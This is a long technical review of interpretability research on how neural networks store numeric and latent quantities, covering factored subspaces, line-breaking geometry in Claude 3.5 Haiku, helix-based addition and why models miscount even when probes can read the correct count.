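Holding 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The researchers expected a factored code to need about 10 and a joint code to need 136. The figure for the joint code is below 242 because some directions vary little.

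The full joint code needs 242 dimensions, so the model with a 120-dimensional stream may have used the factored code only because it lacked room. The researchers therefore trained wider models, with up to 480 dimensions. These had ample room for the joint code but still used the factored one.

To find the subspace for each part, they used what they call a vary-one analysis:

1. Fix the symbols of four parts and generate many sequences in which only the fifth part's symbols change.
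2. Record the activations and subtract their mean, which removes the contribution of the four fixed parts.
3. Repeat this with many other choices for the fixed symbols, and pool the results.
4. Run PCA on the pooled activations and keep the leading directions.

This avoids the distortion from correlated labels but requires control over the data. When one part influences another, changing the first also changes the second, so the researchers used regression for such data. Regression has the same limits as any other probe.

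The dimensions of the five separate subspaces added up to 14, while their union had 12. The sum exceeded ten mostly because the two quantum processes spread over about four dimensions each. Comparing the two totals can rule out a large shared part, but it doesn't measure angles, so the researchers are wrong to take near-equality as a sign of near-orthogonality. For example, two lines at 60° share no direction, so their dimensions also add up to the dimension of the plane they span.

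The overlap score averages the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces. In untrained networks, the five subspaces overlapped substantially. During training, the overlap fell for all ten pairs of parts, but only in each part's first two principal components, which carry most of the information about that part.

The separation was already visible in the input vectors, before the first layer. These vectors had about 12 significant directions, two for each part with three symbols and three for each part with four. So the model had learned from the order of the tokens alone which of the 432 integers shared a hidden symbol.

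The model again settled at about ten dimensions in another run, where the parts were not fully independent. The researchers arranged the parts in a chain, so that the symbols of earlier parts changed the behaviour of later ones. Every influence passed through printed symbols, so the parts were still conditionally independent given those symbols.

### When separation loses information

The researchers then broke conditional independence by replacing some tokens at random. An observer cannot tell which tokens were replaced, and this links the parts in a way that separate lists cannot store. For example, if a token implies a symbol that the first machine would rarely print, the token is probably noise, so it should also count for less as evidence about the second machine.

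The experiments used replacement rates from 0.1% to 50%. At every rate, the models first collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At rates up to 5%, they stayed close to that number. At rates of 10% and above, they later expanded into more dimensions, which lowered their prediction error. Even at high rates, though, the final activations looked more like the factored code than the joint one.

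The researchers conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring. A more general explanation is that gradient descent first learns whatever reduces the error most. Tracking each part separately removes most of the error, and tracking the links between them removes the rest. Both explanations predict the early collapse. Either way, a trained model may keep dependent quantities in separate subspaces, so finding such subspaces in a language model does not show that the quantities are independent.

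Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a running summary, showed the pattern less clearly. A plain recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed about 10 of them to capture 95% of the variance, like the transformer, while one with 64 dimensions needed about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, behaved like the 64-dimensional network with only 32 dimensions. A linear map could recover all five parts from every network, and even a recurrent network with 256 dimensions came closer to the factored code than to the joint one. These counts suggest that factoring isn't limited to transformers, but they don't establish that the subspaces in recurrent networks are at right angles.

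### From artificial symbols to text

The five-part data are far simpler than language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used more realistic data by having the language model Gemma-2-2B write ordinary prose while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring of eight. A small transformer trained from scratch on this prose learned to track the hidden direction. A linear readout explained 49% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs and picked the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

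The experiment planted only one variable, so it cannot test separation, but it does show how averaging can mislead. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in their first two principal components, partly because activations still carried information about the previous state for a few tokens after each change. The previous state was always a neighbour, so each state's average was shifted towards those of its neighbours. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the first two components. A weaker ring remained in another plane, where it explained 38% of the variance. The true order of the states fitted best out of all 2,520 possible orders.

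The same effect could contribute to the curves for character counts. If a model at count 42 assigns almost as much probability to 41 and 43, its average activation for 42 lies near those for 41 and 43, even if the model has a separate, perpendicular direction for each count. The average activations therefore reflect both the probabilities the model assigns to the counts and how the directions for the counts are arranged.

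Line width resembles a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout a document. Ray, Riechers and Shai studied this case in *The geometry of nonergodic composition* by generating each sequence with one of two three-state machines, chosen at the start. An observer must infer both which machine is running and what state it is in. The theory predicts that each machine's three-state pattern grows or shrinks with the probability that the machine is running. A linear map recovered this pattern from a trained transformer with an R² of 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained one.

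Here one piece of knowledge scales the other rather than simply adding to it. Ray and colleagues also found that the low-dimensional patterns were cleanest when the network's initial weights were small, so the geometry depends partly on how a model is trained, not only on its data.

### Are the counts conditionally independent?

No published study has applied the factoring theorem to line breaking. The argument below is an inference from the theorem's definitions and the rules of the task.

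An ideal reader who knows the length of every token knows that the character count at "called" in the aluminum prompt is 42, whatever the line width is. The width is still uncertain and could be anything from 49 to 52. A quantity known for certain is conditionally independent of everything else, so count and width are conditionally independent for this reader.

A line break resets the character count to zero and narrows the range of possible line widths. The count and width are then independent, because the new count is zero for every possible width. But a break after 49 characters implies different bounds on the width than a break after 47, so what the break implies about the width depends on the count before it. This violates the theorem's condition, which is sufficient for independence but not necessary.

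Count and width are correlated across a whole dataset, but conditional independence concerns what remains uncertain after reading one particular text.

A real model miscounts, and its errors do create a link between count and width. Suppose it assigns equal probability to counts of 46 and 50 and, independently, to widths of 48 and 52. Taking into account that the current line has not passed the limit rules out a count of 50 with a width of 48, which leaves three combinations with probability 1/3 each. Now a count of 50 implies a width of 52. Separate lists of probabilities for count and width would still give the impossible combination a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The factored code would therefore be slightly lossy, losing 0.25 bits of information about how count and width are related.

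The theorem hardly applies to these two quantities in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it describes a single vector that summarizes the whole past. Gurnee and colleagues found the line width only at line breaks and the character count at the current token, so the weak alignment between the two curves neither supports nor contradicts the theorem.

Characters remaining and next-word length are a better case, because the model holds both at the same token. The program that rewrapped the prose moved only the line breaks, so the line width has no influence on the next word. Just before the model decides whether to break the line, the two quantities are conditionally independent, even if both are uncertain. The probability of a break is then

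P(break) = Σᵣ P(r characters remain) · P(next word is longer than r)

and a model can calculate it from two separate lists.

The next word's length and the line width stop being independent once the line break appears, because the break shows that the word was too long for the previous line. After a first line of 49 characters, a next word that needs four characters, including its space, implies a limit of at most 52, while one that needs ten allows a limit of up to 58. But the new line is empty at this point and almost any word fits, so a model that didn't use this dependence would rarely make a mistake.

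The theorem therefore allows lossless separation where Haiku's two subspaces are nearly perpendicular, but its prediction for the number of dimensions fits much less well. With 15 possible values for each quantity, two full lists of probabilities take 14 + 14 = 28 dimensions, and a joint code takes 224. The boundary that Gurnee and colleagues tested used only three dimensions. Haiku seems to store rough estimates on short curves rather than a separate probability for every length. Independence might explain why the two curves lie in separate subspaces, but not why Haiku stores each quantity on a curve.

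### Other reasons for right angles

In the five-part experiment, the subspaces overlapped before training and separated during it. Chance cannot explain this change, even though it makes directions nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar result in image encoders. Directions for different concepts, such as shape and position, had an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 in trained encoders and 0.32 in an untrained one.

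Two random directions in 768 dimensions, a common width for such encoders, typically have a cosine of about 0.04. So the trained encoders separated concepts better than an untrained network did, but less well than random directions would. The untrained network is a more realistic baseline than random directions because activations do not spread evenly. Gurnee and colleagues report neither baseline for Haiku's two subspaces.

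A second explanation is interference, the leakage of one stored feature into the reading of another. In the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, the reconstructed value of feature i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all other features, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If the features are unrelated, the sum is noise, and training makes the dot products small.

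When features are correlated, leakage between them can help. If two features always have the same value f, a network can store both along one direction with a weight of 1/√2 each. Reading either one then gives f/2 from itself plus f/2 from the other, which adds up to the correct value, f. In autoencoders trained on word co-occurrence in Wikipedia text, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas" in this way.

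Related words clustered more when the model had less space to represent them. With 10,000 words, the clusters were distinct in 200 dimensions and weaker in 800. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought them back. The five-part models had plenty of space and no weight decay, so they were poorly suited to showing this effect.

Interference matters only between features that are active at the same time. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which almost never appear together, so a model can use the same dimensions for both and rely on context to tell them apart. This fits both of Haiku's arrangements, since characters remaining and next-word length are active on the same token, while width and count are not.

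A third possible reason for perpendicular directions is that later layers require them. The line-break decision alone does not, because a single comparison of two lengths works at any angle except zero. Uselis and colleagues prove that perpendicular directions are necessary under stricter conditions. They consider linear readouts for each concept, trained by gradient descent on only some combinations of concepts. These readouts must classify all other combinations correctly and give the same probabilities whichever combinations were used for training. If each concept has two values, the activation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and the directions of change for different concepts must be perpendicular. The proof does not assume that the concepts are independent.

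For example, let u be the unit vector added when a line is nearly full and v the unit vector added when the next word is long. Suppose the training data for a "nearly full" readout never includes a long word on a line with plenty of room. The training points are then 0 for lines with room, and u and u + v for lines that are nearly full. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two groups. That boundary is halfway between 0 and u, so the readout outputs "nearly full" when the activation's dot product with u exceeds 0.5.

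| Angle between u and v | Reading for the unseen combination, v | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | correct |
| 60° | 0.5 | exactly on the boundary |
| 45° | 0.71 | wrong |

Real encoders only partly meet this ideal. In the encoders Uselis and colleagues tested, a sum of one vector per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variance that the readouts use. Encoders whose representations were closer to such a sum also did better on unseen combinations of concepts. The proof assumes that the encoder is fixed and only the readouts are retrained, while all parts of a language model are trained together.

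*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reaches a related result without requiring right angles. A system that answers many yes-or-no questions about some hidden variables as well as possible must contain an estimate of those variables. Answering only whether the next word fits requires just the difference between the two lengths. Haiku also has features for words that barely fit and features that lower the probability of long words in general, which may be one reason it keeps both numbers.

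Finally, whether a network separates two variables may depend more on which combinations of values occur than on whether the variables are independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, studied networks whose neurons cannot have negative activity and which keep total activity low. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each run from −1 to 1. If both can be −1 at once, a neuron that responds to their sum must add a constant of 2 to stay non-negative. Two neurons that respond to one variable each need a constant of 1. Energy use grows with the square of the constant, so mixing the variables uses 4 units and separating them uses 1 + 1 = 2. If the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1, so mixing uses 1 unit and separating still uses 2.

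Count and width lack such a corner because a high count never occurs with a narrow width. By this reasoning, a network should mix them, and the most efficient mixture would be width minus count, the number of characters remaining, which is never negative. Characters remaining and word length occur in nearly all combinations, so they should stay separate. This again matches Haiku, but only loosely, because Dorrell and colleagues explain when single neurons respond to one variable, whereas the question in Haiku is about subspaces of the residual stream, where values can be negative.

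### An experiment that would separate the explanations

All of these explanations are consistent with nearly perpendicular subspaces for characters remaining and next-word length, so measuring the angle in Haiku would not distinguish between them. Researchers would have to change the training data and see whether the angle changes.

One way is to train small models on text in which longer words tend to appear when more room is left on the line, while every combination of room and word length still occurs. The text should make the line width clear from the start, for example by stating it, so that an ideal reader knows exactly how much room is left. Room and word length then remain conditionally independent even though they are correlated. The researchers would measure the angle with a vary-one analysis, because the correlation would distort ordinary averages.

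| Explanation | Expected angle between the two directions |
|---|---|
| Chance | about 90°, and no closer to it than in an untrained model |
| Conditional independence | about 90°, since separation still loses nothing |
| Interference | below 90°, especially in narrow models or with weight decay |
| A single later comparison | 90° or more, since a smaller angle leaves less room for noise |
| Separate readouts for unseen combinations | about 90° |
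| Range of combinations | about 90°, since no corner is missing |

An angle clearly below 90° would favour the interference explanation, while one well above 90° would suggest that the comparison shapes the geometry. If the angle stayed at 90°, the researchers could remove passages that combine little room with long words from the training text. Under the range explanation, the two quantities would then begin to mix. Under the readout explanation, they would stay perpendicular if the model still handled the missing combination correctly.

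## Numbers in other tasks: separate directions and failed readout

Separate directions are useful in line breaking because later layers read both numbers. Models also represent different properties of numbers in separate directions during arithmetic, comparisons and counting, but the separation doesn't always help. When a model miscounts, a probe can often recover the correct count from its activations.

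### Magnitude, parity and primality

Hu and colleagues recorded activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in short sentences, at a layer three quarters of the way through each of several models. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematical text, they used regression to find a direction for magnitude. For the parity direction, they took the difference between the average activations for odd and even numbers, and they found the primality direction the same way from primes and composites. The magnitude direction is 88.8° from the parity direction and 68.8° from the primality direction.

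The parity angle is about what chance would give, since two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically meet at about 89°. The primality angle is far from chance, but it could arise because primality correlates with magnitude. From 1 to 9, the odd and even numbers both average 5, but the primes (2, 3, 5, 7) average 4.25 and the composites (4, 6, 8, 9) average 6.75. The difference between the average activations for primes and composites therefore includes two and a half steps of magnitude. Even if the model stored primality exactly perpendicular to magnitude, the measured angle would be less than 90°. It would be 68.8° if primality moved the activation about six and a half times as far as one step of magnitude does.

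Hu and colleagues attribute the tilt to composites becoming more common among larger numbers, which is the same correlation. Comparing the primes 5 and 7 with the composites 4 and 8 would largely remove that correlation, because both pairs average 6.

The wording of the sentences is another problem. In one of the parity sentences, "The set of odd numbers includes three", "odd" comes before "three", so the parity direction may partly reflect the word "odd" rather than a property of the number.

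The researchers also compared the subspaces for whole tasks, such as stating a quantity, multiplying, or naming the next number. Most pairs have an overlap ratio below 0.2, but the ratio for naming the next number and naming the previous one is 0.36 to 0.42. The canonical correlations between tasks are typically 0.80 to 0.90, which suggests that linear maps can convert one task's arrangement of the numbers into another's.

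Canonical correlation analysis needs plenty of data, but Hu and colleagues had only 45 activations per task, from nine numbers in five sentences each. If they had kept 20 components for each task, even unrelated data would have given canonical correlations of about 0.67 (the square root of 20/44). The reported correlations are therefore hard to judge without a chance value.

Differences in wording among the five sentences also affect the overlap ratio. They account for part of the variance within a task, so two sets of sentences for the same task might also overlap little. The study therefore gives some evidence for separate task subspaces, but it didn't edit the activations, so it can't show that the separation prevents errors.

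### Comparing birth years along a line

Models can make some comparisons without a curve or a rotation. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They used partial least squares, a regression method that finds a few directions in the activations that vary with a target number. In Llama 3 8B, five directions predicted birth years, death years and latitudes with an R² above 0.8.

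The researchers then added a multiple of the first of these directions to the activation at the second name and counted how often the model's answer changed. For birth and death years, this changed far more answers than adding a random direction did, but only in about the first half of the layers. For latitude, it changed only slightly more answers than a random direction did. The model was right on only 56% of latitude comparisons even with the best prompt, so it may hardly use latitude to answer them.

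The measure counts every changed answer, whether or not it changed in the expected direction. Cristiano was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987, so moving Messi's birth year later should leave the answer at "yes", while moving it before 1985 should change it to "no". Checking for this pattern would be a stronger test of whether the edit changes the year rather than just disturbing the comparison.

The answer to these questions depends only on which year is larger, so a straight line is enough and the score doesn't need a peak like a boundary head's.

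The model still has to distinguish one person's year from the other's. If attention heads copied both years to the last token along the same direction, the activation would contain only their sum, which stays the same when the names are swapped. The model therefore needs two distinct directions, as in the second line-breaking comparison. El-Shangiti and colleagues show that edits to one person's attribute can change the answer, but they don't show how the model combines the two attributes.

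### Adding numbers on a helix

Unlike comparison, addition requires the model to produce a new number. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described each number's activation with a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with four circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The directions for the different circles are mostly orthogonal, so a later layer can read the last digit from the period-10 circle with little interference from the period-100 circle.

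To add 37 and 25, the model can add their angles on each circle. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36°, so 37 is at 252° (seven units past zero) and 25 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is 72° past a full turn, so the last digit is 2. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 133.2° and 90°, and their sum of 223.2° corresponds to 62.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs use it to raise the score of the answer.

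To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a different problem and replaced the activation at the first number with the helix fitted to the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points. Using the whole original activation instead raised it by 8.3 points, and using that activation's first nine principal components raised it by 6.1. The helix did worse than the principal components for division by five, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so it doesn't capture everything the model stores about a number.

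Adding differs from comparing in how far the circle must turn. A boundary head turns the count's curve by a fixed amount that its weights determine. In addition, the model must turn the first number's circle by an angle that depends on the second number:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

A linear map can't compute these products. In a comparison, the dot product of the query and key does the multiplication and gives a single score, cos(α − β). Addition needs both coordinates of a new point, and GPT-J computes them mostly in its MLPs.

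### A count the digit scores may miss

A number can also be present in an activation without affecting the next token. The final map of a language model, called the output head, has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The score of a digit k is the dot product of its row w_k with the last activation. If the model stores a count n as n·u, this part of the activation contributes

n · (w_k · u)

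to the score of digit k. If all the digit rows are perpendicular to u, the contribution is zero for every count, and the output head can't use this direction to choose between digits.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) argues that this is why language models miscount. Its prompts give a short passage and ask, for example, how many cats it mentions. When Qwen3-8B could choose only among the digits 1 to 9, it was right 13.7% of the time, barely better than the 11.1% expected from guessing. But linear probes recovered the count with an R² above 0.99.

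The main layer-by-layer results come from activations averaged over the tokens that name the animals, not from the last token, which the output head reads. A probe can recover the total from such an average even if no single token holds it. For example, if the tokens carry running counts from 1 to n, their average is (n + 1)/2. But Garcia also trained probes at the last token, and these reach an R² of at least 0.99 from layer 2 onwards, so the last token also carries information about the total.

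The average cosine between the probe directions and the output head's rows for number tokens is 0.016, close to the chance level of 0.013 for random directions, and no layer exceeds 0.032. Directions for things the model does output are better aligned. A probe for the model's own next token has a cosine of 0.115 with the output head, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the cosines between probes and the rows for the answer letters are 0.31 to 0.48. The alignment also depends on how the count direction is found. PCA and differences between averages both gave cosines of about 0.04, three times the chance level.

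A chance-level cosine alone can't explain the errors. Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% of counting questions correctly when they were phrased in more natural language, even though the average cosine was only 0.015. In most layers a low cosine is harmless because later layers can turn the count towards the digit rows.

A low cosine in the last layer doesn't guarantee failure either, because the effect on a score also depends on the lengths of the vectors. When Garcia trained the digit rows on counting prompts, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 51.5%, even though the rows' cosine with the count direction rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, which is still within the range described as misaligned.

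The argument therefore depends on two repairs. The first retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, 36,864 weights in total. The second used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, to adapt the query and value matrices of every attention layer.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Choice among nine digits | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 0% |
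| Attention adapted | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The figures are for counting entities such as cats, except the 83.1%, which is for a mixture of entity counting, letter counting and addition. When trained on entity counting alone, the adapted model scored 94.5% to 97.0% in free generation.

Retraining the nine rows fails in free generation because the model starts with text such as "Let's see" instead of a digit, which the new rows can't prevent. When Garcia restricted the repaired model to digits, its accuracy was 59.2%.

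The nine-row repair trains nine rows of the output head to pick the right digit, which is the same as training a nine-way linear probe on the last activation and installing it in the output head. Its success shows that the original rows missed usable information about the count, but not why. They may have been poorly aligned with the count, or a late layer may have added a strong signal for a wrong digit. Retraining could make the rows insensitive to this signal even if the original rows had been well aligned with the count.

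Adapting attention changes the activations themselves. When the output head was applied to the last layer, this adaptation raised the correct digit's median rank among all tokens from about 56,000th to first, which fits the misalignment account. The results of a smaller comparison of adapters, with one random seed each, fit it less well. Adapting only the MLPs gave 96% accuracy in free generation, although the correct digit ranked 3,384th. Adapting queries and values raised the digit to 9th but gave 63.5% accuracy. So accuracy can improve without the count becoming much easier to decode with the output head at that point.

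### Where other studies find the count is lost

Other studies from 2026 also find that the count can be read from a model's activations even when its answer is wrong, but they locate the failure in different places. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how many times a word appears in a list. For ten repetitions of "apple", Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Probes at the last token read the count almost perfectly in both models.

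Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to MLPs about 85% to 93% of the way through the models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the number that the output head ranked highest was 12 before one of these MLPs and 8 after it. With that MLP's output removed, the model still answered 8 for 10 repetitions, and its answer for 12 or 15 changed to 16. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing one late MLP's output with its average output on lists of different words gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 repetitions, but not for 10, 12 or 15.

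So these MLPs contribute to the errors, and the misalignment account doesn't predict that they would. But they are only part of the cause, because removing one rarely restores the right answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top number was already wrong before the MLP's output was added.

The probes in this experiment may also have learned to read the prompt's length instead of a count. The instruction is always the same, so each extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, and a probe could get every count right from length alone.

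*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* separates count from length by mixing the items to count with distractors. In six open models, a probe can read the two numbers independently along nearly orthogonal directions. This is the closest parallel in another task to the line-breaking quantities, but the separation doesn't ensure a correct answer. The models answered only 10% to 48% of the questions with distractors correctly, even for counts that they handled easily in lists of identical items. In three of the six models, the probe gave the exact count more often than the model did.

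Editing the readable count at the last token didn't change the answer, even in the range where the models count correctly. When the researchers instead copied in the whole last-layer activation from a prompt with a different count, the model began its answer as it would for that prompt, even when they set the readable count back to its original value.

The answer instead depends on a small group of directions that start to carry it only late in the network. The models use the same directions when they copy a number from the prompt. In three of the six models, changing the count at all the item positions halfway through the network did change the answer. The models thus use count information from the items, but the direction that a probe finds at the last token can carry the count without affecting the answer. Its angle to the digit rows would then not matter.

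The internal count also degrades in long lists. When lists were too long for a model to count reliably, none of the probes could read the exact number, so failed readout alone does not explain the errors.

In letter counting, information about the correct count is partly lost before the output. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. At the word's last token, probes gave the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. At the prompt's last token, where the model has to answer, accuracy stayed below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B. The last layers then reduced the probability of the correct answer relative to that of the model's wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads accounted for about 9 percentage points of this change and its MLP for about 8.

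The measurements in the last two layers use the output head to read intermediate activations, so they would miss a count that lies in directions the head can't read. The results therefore can't rule out misalignment between the count and the head. But they do show that components near the end push the model towards simple default answers, such as the "1" that Qwen and Gemma models gave to most of these questions.

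Default answers also differ between models. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same lists of 3 to 15 items. With common words, Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of ten correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven, and it often answered 12. Llama 3.1 70B mostly undercounted. When the models were wrong, a probe at the answer position still read the true count 85% to 96% of the time.

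Reversing a late MLP's output at half strength corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on long odd lists in two Qwen models. It corrected only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes similar errors. In Qwen2.5-32B, the edit fixed 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong, so it doesn't simply uncover a correct count.

Ait Hou and colleagues identify a different geometric weakness in the output head. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rows for neighbouring digits are close together, with cosines of up to 0.865. At that cosine, two rows of equal length are only 0.52 times that length apart, so a small late change to the activation can replace one digit with its neighbour. Misalignment would make the digit scores independent of the count, whereas closely spaced rows make them sensitive to small errors. An output head could have both problems. The researchers caution that being able to read the count along a direction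 doesn't prove that the head uses that direction.

Asking the three tested models to list the items before giving the total almost eliminated their errors. They can therefore reach the right answer without any change to their weights.

A study of video models gives the most direct evidence that a model can fail to use information in its last activation. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) tested whether such models can count repeated movements in artificial clips. Every clip lasts four seconds, so its length gives no clue to the count. A linear probe on the same activation that the output head uses recovered the number of repetitions substantially more accurately than the models' answers, which clustered on a few numbers. This locates the failure at the output, but the probe's success doesn't show whether the cause is misaligned output rows or a strong default answer in the same activation.

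Across these experiments, the evidence for failed readout is stronger than the evidence for any single geometric explanation of it. Qwen3-8B counts well on natural questions with the same chance-level cosine, and the six models in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* count correctly without relying on the readable direction at the last token. Both results are evidence against misalignment as a general cause.

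### When separation protects a number and when it leaves it unread

Storing a number along its own direction keeps it separate from other numbers and still usable if the layers that need it read along that direction and the layers that read other numbers don't. How strongly a layer reads the number depends on the dot product between the stored direction and the layer's reading weights. A dot product of zero prevents interference when the layer is reading a different number, but it also prevents a layer that needs this number from reading it.

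In line breaking, the layer that decides whether the word fits uses the difference between the two numbers, so it can use both even though their directions are at right angles. In the counting prompts, the count direction is at about 89° to a typical digit row, so changes in the count barely affect the digit scores unless later layers rotate that direction or the vectors are long.

The angle between the directions of two quantities can therefore show how much they interfere, but not whether the model uses either of them. A number's angle to the rows of the output head means little in early layers, because later layers can still turn its direction towards the right rows. After the last layer, a number whose direction is perpendicular to every digit row can't affect which digit the model outputs.
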